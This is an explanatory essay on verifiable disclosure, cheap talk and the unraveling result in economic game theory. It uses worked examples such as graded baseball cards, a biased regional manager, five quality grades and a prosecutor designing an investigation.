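# Verifiable disclosure and unraveling: honesty between agents whose interests differ

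## Why talk alone is not believed when aims differ

Verifiable disclosure is the sharing of information in a form that the listener can check and the speaker cannot forge, such as an audited account, a laboratory result or a signed record. Economists began to model it around 1980. Their central result, called unraveling, is that under certain conditions a party with something to hide ends up revealing everything, because a skeptical listener treats silence as bad news. The result matters wherever one party knows something that another needs to know and the two want different things. How much verification adds depends on how much the listener can learn from talk alone, which is usually a little.

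In 2001, Ken Griffey Jr.'s 1989 baseball rookie card was sold on eBay both graded and ungraded. A graded card came in a sealed plastic case from a professional grading company, with a condition score of up to 10 and a serial number that anyone could look up on the company's website. An ungraded card came with only the seller's word about its condition. Condition accounts for most of such a card's value. In May 2001, a Griffey graded 10 sold for $1,450 on average, while an ungraded one that the seller described as a 10 sold for about $94. Grading cost between $6 and $20. A seller who really had a 10 was therefore giving up more than $1,000 by not having it graded, so buyers should have given no weight to a seller's claim that an ungraded card was a 10.

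Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, followed these auctions for seven months and found that buyers paid 33 to 51 percent more for ungraded cards when the seller claimed a grade of 9 or 10 than when the seller claimed a lower grade. They then bought about a hundred ungraded cards, half of them from the sellers who made the boldest claims, and sent them to a grading company. The authentic cards from the bold sellers were no better than the rest, and those sellers were more likely to deliver a counterfeit or nothing.

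The seller is the *sender*, the party that holds private information, and the buyer is the *receiver*, the party that acts on what it hears. The sender's *type* is what it privately knows, here the card's condition. The two parties' interests diverge because the buyer wants the price to follow the condition and the seller wants a high price whatever the condition. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently and everyone's beliefs match what the others do. The eBay market was out of equilibrium because some buyers wrongly thought bold claims went with better cards. Jin and Kato reach the same conclusion. The buyers who won the cards with claims of 10 had less of a track record on the site than the other buyers in the sample.

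Suppose the buyers realize this. If one description still fetched a higher price than the others, every seller would use it, including those with battered cards, and it would soon fetch only the price of an average card. So in equilibrium all the descriptions in use must fetch the same price. This is called *pooling*, where several types of sender send the same message, or messages with the same effect, and the receiver cannot tell the types apart. In the extreme case, called babbling, messages carry no information. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes, that babbling is always an equilibrium when talk is free. If the receiver expects messages to be uninformative, she ignores them, and the sender then has no reason to make them informative.

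### Three reasons to believe a message

Sometimes a listener believes a message because both parties want the same thing. When a passenger with a map tells the driver to take the next exit, the driver takes it because both of them want to arrive, although the passenger could have named any other exit just as easily. A message is *cheap talk* if any type of sender can send it without effort or penalty, whether it is true or false. The term does not imply that the listener should distrust the message, since cheap talk between friends with a common aim can convey everything the speaker knows.

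A message can also be credible because a sender without the claimed quality would lose more than it gained by sending it. Such a message is called a *costly signal*. For example, a manufacturer might promise to repair its machines for free for five years. A firm whose machines break down would spend more on repairs than it earned from the extra sales, so only a firm with sound machines makes the promise.

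A message can also be believed because senders of the wrong type can't send it. For example, a card seller can show a sealed case marked with a grade of 9 and a serial number that checks out. The owner of a worse card may want the money just as badly but has no such case to show. This is *hard evidence*, a message that only some types can send, so receiving it rules out the others.

Costly signals and hard evidence look alike from the buyer's chair, and the difference matters for the rest of the subject. The maker of bad machines *could* offer the warranty and chooses not to. Its restraint depends on the sums, and if the prize for passing as a good firm grows large enough, the bad firm will pay too. With hard evidence the size of the prize is irrelevant, at least as long as forgery stays out of reach. Wolitzky draws the formal line in the same place: in cheap talk the set of messages a sender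 can choose from is the same in every state of the world, and with hard evidence it changes with the state. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into these two families, one in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie and one in which they can say anything. (The paper's own model, as its title suggests, lies in between: lies are possible and carry a price.)

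### How much a biased adviser can convey

The card seller is an extreme case because he wants a high price whatever he knows. Most advisers share some of their listener's aims. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a typical one, a regional manager who knows local conditions and advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. Both she and headquarters want more capacity when conditions are good and less when they are bad. But she likes running a large division, so she always wants somewhat more than headquarters does.

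*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard account of this middle ground. In its simplest version, the sender's type is a number t, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The sender sends a free message, and the receiver then picks an action a. The receiver's loss is (a − t)², so it wants a to equal t. The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so she wants a to be higher than t by a fixed amount b, her bias, which both sides know.

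If b = 0.05 and headquarters takes every number at face value, a manager who knows that the right figure is 0.40 will report 0.45 and get exactly what she wants. If headquarters learns to subtract 0.05, she will report 0.50. Whatever correction headquarters applies, she gains by adding a little more, so precise reports cannot be part of an equilibrium.

A manager who wants slightly more capacity than headquarters would give her can still be believed if her reports are vague. Suppose headquarters will act on only three messages, "low", "middling" and "high". Then even her smallest possible lie is a large one. A manager in the middle of the "low" range tells the truth, because saying "middling" would bring her far more capacity than she wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains her type.

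The number of intervals follows from the types on the borders. A manager exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages; otherwise types just beside her would switch. Headquarters responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. The border type's ideal action, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, and a line of algebra turns this into a rule: each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the lengths add up to N times the shortest one plus 2N(N − 1)b, and that total has to equal 1. The shortest interval can have a positive length only if

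2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The largest whole number N that satisfies this is the greatest number of messages that can carry distinct meanings.

For b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6, which satisfies the rule, and four give 1.2, which does not, so the manager has three messages. The intervals run from 0 to 0.133, from 0.133 to 0.467 and from 0.467 to 1, and headquarters responds with 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. Higher claims are vaguer, as one would expect when the manager is always tempted to overstate. For b = 0.25, even two intervals fail, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1 and the rule requires a value below 1. Headquarters therefore learns nothing and chooses 0.5 every time, even though the two sides' ideal actions differ by only a quarter of the scale.

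More precise communication requires a much smaller bias. According to the thresholds Jain and Roy list, two messages require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24. By the same formula, ten messages require a bias below 1/180. The sender can reveal her type in full only if the bias is exactly zero.

The manager is also worse off when headquarters learns less. On average, headquarters loses 0.083 if it learns nothing and 0.016 with the three messages at b = 0.05. The manager's average loss is higher than headquarters' by b², or 0.0025, and she would lose only that 0.0025 if headquarters always knew the truth. Before learning her type, she would therefore gladly give up the power to exaggerate in return for being credible, but she cannot do so with words alone.

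### Why a wider channel does not help

The algebra above does not depend on *bandwidth*, the number of different messages a channel can carry whether or not anyone believes them. With b = 0.05, headquarters will sort the manager's reports into only three categories, even if each report is forty pages long. A channel of two binary digits can carry four messages, one more than needed.

Wolitzky's notes contain a proof that covers much more than the uniform case. Take any two actions that the sender can bring about in equilibrium. Some type is indifferent between them, and types below her prefer the lower action while types above her prefer the higher one. The receiver knows this, so it never takes the lower action when the type is above that border, or the higher action when the type is below it. The receiver's ideal action at the border must therefore lie between the two. The sender's ideal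 action must also lie between them, since she is indifferent. These two ideals are at least a bias apart, so the two equilibrium actions are as well, and a finite scale can fit only a limited number of actions with that spacing. Adding words to the language changes none of these steps, so the extra words only become synonyms.

In *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender*, Vora and Kulkarni (2020) study a receiver that commits in advance to how it will interpret every possible message. Its best plan is to interpret only some messages correctly and deliberately misread the rest, which leaves the sender fewer profitable lies. Trying to recover more of the truth would give the sender more room to deceive. The receiver then learns the truth at a rate equal to the smaller of the channel's capacity and a capacity that depends only on the sender's preferences, so here too, widening the channel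 eventually stops helping.

A less reliable channel can even convey more information. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that in the uniform model a small chance of messages getting lost can make both parties better off at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which one player can communicate only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time. There are two possible states, and he sends the pigeon in only one of them. If it arrives, the other player knows the state. If it does not, she cannot tell whether it was lost or never sent. This doubt moderates her response to silence enough that he is willing to use the pigeon honestly, whereas a reliable messenger would have conveyed no information.

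The number of messages is a maximum. Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, down to babbling, in which messages convey no information. There are decent reasons to expect the most informative equilibrium. Both parties prefer it in the uniform model, and Veller and Hayward (2018), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, found that it comes to dominate in a simplified version of the game when populations of senders and receivers adapt by imitation and occasional mutation.

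But the ceiling is often too low as a forecast of behavior. People in laboratory experiments frequently reveal more than any equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) review those experiments in *Truthful AI Advisors* and put eight language models in the sender's role. They found the same pattern on a larger scale, with messages carrying 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as in the most informative equilibrium. Most of the models' reports were the true number plus the bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. A receiver can benefit from this openness for as long as it lasts, but the equilibrium count describes how much information is left once the sender takes every opportunity to mislead for her own gain.

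### Where talk does better

Crawford and Sobel's result assumes one sender who speaks once about one quantity that varies continuously. Each of these conditions matters. For example, if the quantity can take only a few widely spaced values, a sender with a small bias may have no reason to lie, because even the nearest false report would push the receiver's action past the one she wants.

Repeated dealings help because the receiver can later punish a sender for what it finds out. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the same game between very patient players and considers only arrangements that the two would not later agree to abandon. The results range from babbling to full revelation. As the bias grows, the receiver's best outcome gets worse, but its loss levels off at about 0.017, close to the loss with three messages in a single meeting at b = 0.05. These results require the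 sender to keep taking part under the same name. On eBay, Jin and Kato encountered two sellers who built up good ratings, took payment for a series of cards they never delivered, collected more than twenty complaints, and then abandoned their accounts, which cost almost nothing to replace.

When there are several senders, the receiver can compare their reports. If every sender dislikes some action, the receiver can threaten to take it whenever the reports disagree, so that no sender gains by being the only one to lie. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and notes that the assumption behind it is not necessarily realistic. The scheme also assumes that the senders cannot coordinate on the same false report, which is less plausible when they share a bias.

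Several dimensions also help in a different way, by letting even a seller who only wants a sale say something useful. Wolitzky uses an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller does not care which. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value to her of walking away. If the seller says that both goods are excellent, the buyer learns nothing. If he says which is *better*, he has no motive to lie, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. But he can only credibly rank the goods, not say how good either is, and his honesty depends on perfect indifference. If his margin were slightly higher on one good, he would recommend that one. Wolitzky raises a similar doubt about equilibria in which the sender is indifferent between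 messages.

In each of these cases, talk works because the parties find or create a common interest. They may have future dealings worth protecting, the senders may all fear the same punishment, or the seller may be neutral on the question at hand. Without a common interest, the buyer again has to discount the seller's descriptions.

### Not lying and not withholding

Everyday speech uses "honest" both for saying nothing false, the narrow sense, and for withholding nothing relevant, which is better called candor. The manager with three messages is honest in equilibrium but not candid. When she says "high", her type is in the high range and headquarters understands her correctly, but "high" covers more than half the scale and she knows the exact figure. Because of her bias, headquarters gets less detail, but it is never deceived. The eBay sellers who falsely claimed 10s were not honest. The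 sellers who made no claim about condition told no lie, and buyers paid them no less than they paid sellers who made modest claims.

In a *disclosure game*, also called a persuasion game, the sender may withhold hard evidence but cannot forge it, so the rules prevent her from lying. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the usual formal version, in which a sender may present any set of types that includes her true one. For example, the owner of a card that merits a 7 can prove that it is a 7 or that it is at least a 5, or she can prove nothing by presenting the set of all grades. She cannot prove that it is a 9. The paper's practical examples include a driver who may show an insurer her record and a worker who may show a prospective employer her current pay. Neither has to show anything, and a driver with two accidents has good reason to withhold her record.

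So if evidence cannot be forged, the receiver has half of what they want. The sender still chooses whether to be candid, and their aims differ from the receiver's as much as before. Can evidence also secure candor from a sender who would rather mislead and shares no interests with the receiver?

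## The unraveling argument, step by step

Evidence can produce honesty between agents whose interests differ, and the proof takes only a few lines. Several economists arrived at it within about three years, mostly while studying other questions. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the term "unraveling" to a labor-market example that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 1978. Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied company takeovers and the laws that make a bidder state its purpose in buying shares. Bonetti, Duro and Ormazabal (2020), in *Disclosure Regulation and Corporate Acquisitions*, credit the pair's work of that year with showing that a bidder who has to reveal its intentions lets other investors profit from what it knows, which makes takeovers less rewarding. If compulsory disclosure can do this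 harm, it matters how much people would disclose without it.

A year later, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalized the result and asked whether a monopolist with a new product can mislead buyers about its quality. With many sellers the answer is fairly obvious, since those with good products will disclose their quality and thereby expose those with bad ones. A monopolist has no rivals to expose it, so this case is a harder test. To make the case for concealment as strong as he could, Grossman also assumed that customers buy once and never talk to later customers, so the seller has no reputation to protect.

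In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gave economists the first general way to say that one piece of news about a product or a firm is more favorable than another. Roughly, news x is more favorable than news y if x leaves everyone more optimistic than y does, whatever they believed beforehand. He applied this idea to share prices, employee bonuses, auctions, and a salesman who may withhold facts but may not misstate them. The salesman's problem is the first of what Milgrom called games of persuasion. He wanted to know when a buyer can rely on a salesman, and how well a courtroom informs a judge when both sides show only what suits them.

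### The rules of the game

In the disclosure game, the sender can present any set of types that includes her true one. We number the types from lowest to highest quality and write t for the sender's type and m for her message, the set she presents. With five types, a seller of type 4 can send {4}; {4, 5}, which means "at least 4"; or {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which amounts to saying nothing.

Receivers see m but not t. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the receivers are buyers who pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and the seller wants the highest price she can get, whatever her quality.

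In equilibrium, buyers who see a message m must put all their weight on types in m, because the evidence rules out the rest. If some type sends m, their beliefs must also match what sellers actually do. If no type sends m, buyers have no experience that could contradict their beliefs, so they may believe anything the evidence allows, and they may be very suspicious of the seller.

### Five grades of quality

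Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Start by imagining that every type keeps quiet. A silent seller is then of average quality, and buyers pay 3. Types 4 and 5 are worth more than that and can prove it, so they disclose. (Type 3 gets 3 either way.) Once buyers realize that 4 and 5 have left, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, and its price falls. The rest follows in the same way:

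| Types that buyers think are silent | Price of silence | Types that would rather disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the end, every other type has disclosed, and type 1 doesn't care whether she discloses, since buyers pay her 1 either way. Buyers know the quality of every product, including the one whose seller said nothing.

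The table applies even when there is only one seller and one sale. The five types are then the five qualities the buyers think she might have, and each row is a step in their reasoning. They ask what a seller of quality 5 would have done in her place, then a seller of quality 4, and so on down. Grossman stresses that the buyers need no experience of how sellers behave. They only need to work out who would find silence profitable. Dranove and Jin describe unraveling as a sequence of events in which the best firms disclose first and the others follow, and it may happen that way in a market with many sellers.

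Vague statements unravel just as silence does. Suppose a seller says "at least 3". If types 3, 4 and 5 all said this, buyers would pay 4. Type 5 would then do better to show her exact quality, which would lower the price to 3.5. Type 4 would then do the same, leaving only type 3. Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The same reasoning applies to claims that don't just state a minimum. If a seller says her quality is 3, 6 or 7, rational buyers will infer that it is 3.

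A seller can therefore fully reveal its type without stating it exactly. If a seller of each type t says "at least t", buyers who read the claims skeptically learn the seller's true type.

### Why a fully revealing equilibrium exists

The table makes the result plausible, but it does not separate the weaker claim that full revelation is an equilibrium from the stronger claim that it is the only one, and the two need different proofs.

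For the weaker claim, suppose buyers assume that every message comes from the lowest type in it. This is *skepticism*, reading a vague or missing disclosure as coming from the type the sender would least like to be taken for. A seller of type t can send only messages that contain t. The lowest type in such a message is t or lower, so no message can bring her more than t. Showing her exact type brings her t, so she has nothing to gain from any other message.

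The buyers' beliefs are also justified. Only type t sends {t}, so buyers are right about every message they receive. They never receive a vague message m, but if they did, believing that the seller is the lowest type in m would be consistent with the evidence, because m includes that type. This completes the proof. It doesn't use the probabilities of the five grades, so buyers need to know which qualities are possible but not how common each one is.

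The same proof applies beyond prices and quality, as long as every message has a *worst-case type*, a type that no other possible sender of that message would want to be mistaken for. The receiver can then respond to any vague message by assuming it came from the worst-case type, so no sender gains by concealing. Ali and colleagues credit this condition to earlier work by the economists Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter. In the five-grade example, the worst-case type is the lowest grade that could have sent the message, because all sellers want to look better than they are.

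### Why every equilibrium reveals everything

A game can have both a fully revealing equilibrium and several uninformative ones. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages convey no information, and a skeptic might expect something similar here, with sellers staying silent and buyers inferring nothing from their silence.

If two or more types of seller send the same message, buyers pay a price equal to the average quality of the sellers who send it. The best of these sellers is worth more than that, and she could get her full value by proving her exact quality. She would therefore stop sending the shared message, so this cannot be an equilibrium. This is essentially Grossman's proof.

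Milgrom's proof covers all the pools at once. In any equilibrium, each type t receives at least t, since she could always show exactly what she has. Buyers price each message at the expected quality of its senders, so the average price equals the average quality. In the example, the five prices must be at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and they must average 3. Those minimums already average 3, so if any seller received more than her quality, another would have to receive less than hers, and that seller would disclose her quality instead. Every type therefore receives exactly t.

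"Full disclosure" here covers only what matters to the buyer's decision. If two versions of a product are worth the same to buyers, the seller can withhold which one she is selling, and neither proof gives her a reason to reveal it. Milgrom defines the term this way, and Grossman allows the same exception.

Ruling out babbling takes one further requirement. Suppose buyers ignored everything sellers showed them and always paid 3. No seller would then gain by showing anything, and if no seller shows anything, buyers lose nothing by ignoring them. This counts as an equilibrium under a weak definition, but Milgrom calls it unnatural, because a buyer holding proof that a product is a 5 would be foolish to treat it as average. He therefore uses a stricter definition, under which buyers respond sensibly to *any* report, even one they never expected to see. Buyers can sensibly ignore cheap talk when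 it carries no information, but proof is informative whatever they expected.

The stronger claim also requires more of the setting than the weaker one. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), the receiver chooses from a short list of actions, such as buying or not buying, and pools can then survive. Suppose the price in the five-grade example is fixed at 3.5, and a buyer can only take it or leave it. The fully revealing equilibrium still exists, and in it only types 4 and 5 make a sale. In another equilibrium, types 2, 3, 4 and 5 all prove only that they are "at least 2". Their average quality is 3.5, just enough for the buyer to go ahead. Types 4 and 5 make it possible for types 2 and 3 to sell, but have no reason to separate from them because the price would be the same. The buyer breaks even, but would have gained from knowing which products were 4s and 5s.

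The best type in a pool must therefore *strictly* gain by leaving it. When the buyer can adjust the price or quantity by small amounts, a seller who proves a little more always earns a little more money. If the buyer can only say yes or no, a seller who already gets a yes gains nothing by proving more.

### When nobody can show quality but anyone can see a failure

The other half of Grossman's paper extends the argument to qualities that a seller knows but cannot prove. Nobody can demonstrate at reasonable cost how well a car is built, but the buyer and seller can both see when it breaks down.

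Suppose a machine is worth $100 to a buyer if it works and $20 if it fails. The seller knows the chance of failure and the buyer does not. With a full warranty, the seller pays the buyer $80 if the machine fails. The buyer then gets $100 of value either way, and will pay up to $100 without asking about quality. At that price, a seller whose machines fail 10 percent of the time keeps $92 on average, while one whose machines fail half the time keeps $60.

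Suppose the second seller tries to avoid offering a warranty by selling the machine for $85 without one. The buyer can work out which sellers would make this offer. A seller whose machine has failure rate x earns 100 − 80x dollars with the warranty, so she prefers $85 without it only if 100 − 80x is less than 85, which means a failure rate above 18.75 percent. An unwarranted machine is also worth 100 − 80x dollars to the buyer, so any seller who prefers this deal is selling a machine worth less than $85. The buyer should therefore refuse, and the second seller then has to offer the warranty.

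The outcome differs from that of a costly signal, where good firms offer the warranty and bad ones find it too expensive. In Grossman's monopoly, the goods already exist and every type of seller offers the same full warranty. The buyer never learns the quality and doesn't need to, because the seller bears all of its consequences. But buyers draw the same inference as they do from silence, treating anything short of the most reassuring offer as a sign of what the seller is trying to avoid.

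### Why opposed interests do not stop it

Neither proof assumes that the sender and receiver share any interests. In the five-grade example, the seller wants the highest price whatever the true grade, which conflicts with the buyer's interests as much as possible on this question.

The regional manager who advises headquarters on capacity has a bias of 0.25, so she could convey nothing through cheap talk, and headquarters built 0.5 every time. Now suppose she has verifiable figures, which she may show in full, in part or not at all. If her type is 0.60, she wants headquarters to build 0.85. Showing everything gets her 0.60. If she is vague, headquarters assumes the lowest type that fits what she has shown and builds 0.60 or less, so she can't do better than showing everything. A pool of managers who show the same thing and get the average capacity would also break up, because those with types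 above the average would rather prove it. The manager would still reveal everything if her bias were ten times as large. With a bias of 0.25, full disclosure reduces headquarters' average loss from 0.083 to zero and the manager's from about 0.146 to 0.0625, the square of her bias.

The result comes from a conflict among the sender's possible types. Type 5 wants buyers to distinguish her from type 4, and type 4 wants to be distinguished from type 3. Each disclosure makes silence less valuable for the types that have not yet disclosed, and type 1, who would prefer that they all stay silent, cannot stop them. Type 5 could not distinguish herself with words alone, but once she can show evidence that type 1 cannot, disclosing it serves both her interest and the buyers'.

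The receiver does need to know which way the sender would like to mislead. Headquarters reads vague reports pessimistically because it knows the manager always wants more. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give an example in which the receiver has no reason to read silence one way or the other. A centrist incumbent knows which of two challengers, one on the left and one on the right, would suit the times. A voter gets 1 from electing the suitable challenger, 0 from electing the other, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If she doesn't know which challenger is suitable, she keeps the incumbent, since choosing a challenger at random is worth only 0.5. If she finds out, she replaces him, so he wants to say nothing whichever challenger is suitable.

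A fully revealing equilibrium still exists. If the voter takes silence to mean that the left-wing challenger is the better one, she elects that challenger whenever the incumbent is silent, so silence no longer keeps him in office. But she could just as well take it to mean the opposite, since both types of incumbent have exactly the same reason to be silent. Gieczewski and Titova think such an equilibrium should be ruled out. The incumbent could announce that he will reveal nothing whatever the truth is, and in both cases he would benefit if the voter believed him. Their objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the five-grade example, where silence is bad news because the lower types have more to hide.

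### What the sender would give to be bound to silence

A seller who doesn't yet know her quality would often choose to make a binding promise never to disclose it. In the five-grade example, that promise would guarantee her a price of 3. With unraveling she receives 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which also averages 3. The promise is therefore worth nothing to her if she cares only about the average, but it has value if she dislikes risk. For instance, if her satisfaction is the square root of the price, a certain 3 gives her 1.73, while the five prices give her 1.68 on average. A driver who might turn out to have a bad record has the same reason to want an insurer that never asks about it. If disclosure costs even a little, sellers as a group also earn more on average when they all stay silent, because disclosure doesn't change their average price.

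However, she decides whether to disclose after learning her quality. A seller who finds that she has a 5 will break the promise. Buyers know this, so they do not believe the promise from a silent seller either. Only something outside her control, such as a law that forbids disclosure, could make her keep it.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out what a sender can achieve when she *can* commit herself, including to plans subtler than silence. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the just verdict. Both initially think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation before he knows the truth. The judge sees its design, and the prosecutor has to report the result whatever it is.

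The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all of them along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, although the judge understands what he is doing. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing evidence.

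Without the commitment, the prosecutor knows the truth from the start and has evidence he can show or withhold. When the defendant is guilty, he proves it and the judge convicts. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor would like the judge to think the defendant might be guilty. But the judge knows he would have proved guilt if he could, so she acquits whenever he offers no proof. She decides all 100 cases correctly, convicting only the 30 guilty defendants.

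The prosecutor cannot get the other 30 convictions back by imitating the investigation. He would have to let 40 of the 70 innocent defendants go, and once he knows who is innocent, he has no reason to do that. He would try to pass off all 70 as guilty. The judge would then be left with the original 0.3 probability of guilt and would acquit, so the prosecutor could win convictions only by proving guilt in the guilty cases. The commitment made his reports credible because it also obliged him to report results he did not like.

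Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the prosecutor has this opportunity because the judge's response is not proportional to her beliefs. She acquits until the probability of guilt reaches one half, then convicts. In the five-grade example, the price rises in step with expected quality, so no plan of disclosure can raise the seller's average above 3. If the buyer instead faces a fixed price of 3.5, commitment could help the seller, but the most it could bring her is a sale in four cases out of five. She gets that without commitment in the equilibrium where types 2 to 5 prove only that they are "at least 2". Titova and Zhang show more generally that if the receiver has two possible actions and the types vary finely enough, a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well in some equilibrium as a sender who commits in advance. The prosecutor can't match the commitment result with evidence alone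 because he has only two types of defendant and would have to treat identical innocent defendants differently.

### What the argument assumes

Grossman argued that if sellers can disclose for free, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing. Such a requirement might even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits bury the important facts under unimportant ones. He also told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly. That caution was justified, since Dranove and Jin find many markets in which sellers disclose only in part. Restaurants, for example, seldom posted their hygiene reports until regulators made them. The proofs are valid, so in those markets at least one of the following premises must be false.

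1. **Evidence cannot be forged, and it can prove enough.** Each type needs at least one message that no worse type can send. It does not have to be exact, since "at least t" will do. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman then shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those he has seen, but he does not learn how much worse they are.

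2. **The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.** Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." If an honest seller might simply have nothing to show, silence has an innocent explanation, and sellers with bad news can shelter behind it.

3. **Showing the evidence is free.** When only types 1 and 2 are still silent, type 2 gains 0.5 by speaking up. A fee of 0.6 would keep her quiet and stop the chain there.

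4. **The sender gains when the receiver can tell her from worse types.** Full revelation can be an equilibrium if each message has a worst-case type, but it is the *only* equilibrium if some member of every pool strictly prefers to leave. Dranove and Jin's own list of assumptions contains two that belong here: that products differ along a single scale of quality, and that buyers will pay something for any improvement. The premise fails for a customer whose proof that she values a product highly would only lead the seller to charge her more.

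5. **The receiver draws the skeptical inference, and this is common knowledge.** Buyers first have to notice that something is missing. Grossman concedes that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer may have no idea what to ask about. Dranove and Jin add that buyers have to know the range of quality on offer. A maker of less harmful cigarettes who proved that hers were safer would also be telling smokers how dangerous cigarettes are, and she might lose more customers to that news than she won from her rivals. The sellers, for their part, have to expect skepticism. Type 2 discloses only if she thinks that silence will fetch less than 2, which means that she must think buyers have already ruled out type 3. They will have done so only if they think type 3 expected them to rule out types 4 and 5. Each further grade of quality adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs, and whether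 real people reason that far is a question for experiments.

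## What can be proved, and how much of it

In the disclosure game, a seller can prove any true statement about her product, so a seller whose product has quality 4 can always distinguish herself from one whose product has quality 3. People can rarely prove that much. A motorist can prove that she has a license by showing it, but nothing she could show would prove that she has no debts. A degree may prove that its holder has a skill without proving which one. Time can also limit what people prove, since someone who could prove everything in a week may have only ten minutes.

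### Who can show what

An *evidence structure* specifies which types can send which messages. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, illustrates this with pianists. Some play classical music, some blues, some both, and some cannot play. Each may perform one piece or decline.

| Type | Declines | Plays a classical piece | Plays a blues piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot play | yes | no | no |
| Classical only | yes | yes | no |
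| Blues only | yes | no | yes |
| Both styles | yes | yes | yes |

Each column shows what a message proves. A classical piece proves that the pianist is one of the two types with a "yes" in that column, and declining proves nothing, because anyone can decline. With cheap talk, every cell would be a "yes". In the disclosure game, there would be a column for every possible set of types, but Lipman notes that full revelation needs only that each type can either prove exactly what it is or prove nothing.

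People can prove that they can play the piano by playing it, but nobody can prove that they can't, since a good pianist can also refuse to play. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, give the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can prove that he has it by showing it, but he can't prove that he doesn't, because no court can search every place where he might have hidden it.

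Whether such one-sided proof is enough depends on what the sender wants the receiver to believe. In another of Lipman's examples, someone with $20 can prove she has at least $10, but she can't prove she isn't hiding more. Suppose five people have $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5, and a lender offers larger loans to those he thinks are richer. Disclosure then unravels as it did with the five grades, and the lender learns what each person has. Now suppose a charity gives more to those it thinks are poorer. The person with $1 would like to stand out, but each of the others can also show $1, so the charity ends up treating everyone as if she had the average, $3. Skepticism doesn't help the charity, because the poorest applicant would least like to be taken for the person with $5, who can send every message the poorest applicant can.

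Evidence can also be too coarse, and talk may then supply some of the missing information. In Wu (2022), *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, half of a firm's applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 from putting a skilled worker in the right department and loses 2 from any other hire. Every applicant values a job in finance at 2 and a job in accounting at 1. Only skilled applicants have a degree, and analysts and accountants have the same one. If the firm sees only the degree, it has an even chance of choosing the right department and expects to lose 0.5 per hire, so it hires nobody. If it hears only which department each applicant requests, it also hires nobody, because unskilled applicants can make the same requests.

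The degree and the request can work when used together. In one equilibrium, every analyst shows the degree and asks for finance. Half of the accountants do the same, and the other half show the degree and ask for accounting. The firm hires everyone in the last group, because only an accountant would ask for accounting. Two-thirds of those who ask for finance are analysts, so the firm breaks even on them and is willing to hire half. An accountant can then choose between a certain job worth 1 and an even chance of a job worth 2, so she is indifferent between the two requests. The evidence excludes the unskilled, and among the skilled the outcome is the same as in a cheap-talk game. Wu proves that every equilibrium has this form as long as senders can combine their evidence freely.

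### When there is no room for all the evidence

The pianist who plays both styles can prove it with two pieces. If the audition allows only one, he has to choose between a piece that a classical pianist could also play and one that a blues pianist could also play. Bull and Watson call an evidence structure *normal* if each type has a single message that proves everything its separate pieces of evidence could prove. In the table, this means that any other type that can send this message can also send every other message the first type can. The one-piece audition is not normal, because the classical pianist can play the classical piece but not the blues piece.

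A structure is always normal if people can hand over any combination of the documents they have, since each person can then hand over all of them. Bull and Watson think this is common. But they also mention, drawing on work by Lipman and the economist Duane Seppi, that a debate or hearing may leave a party too little time to prove everything it could.

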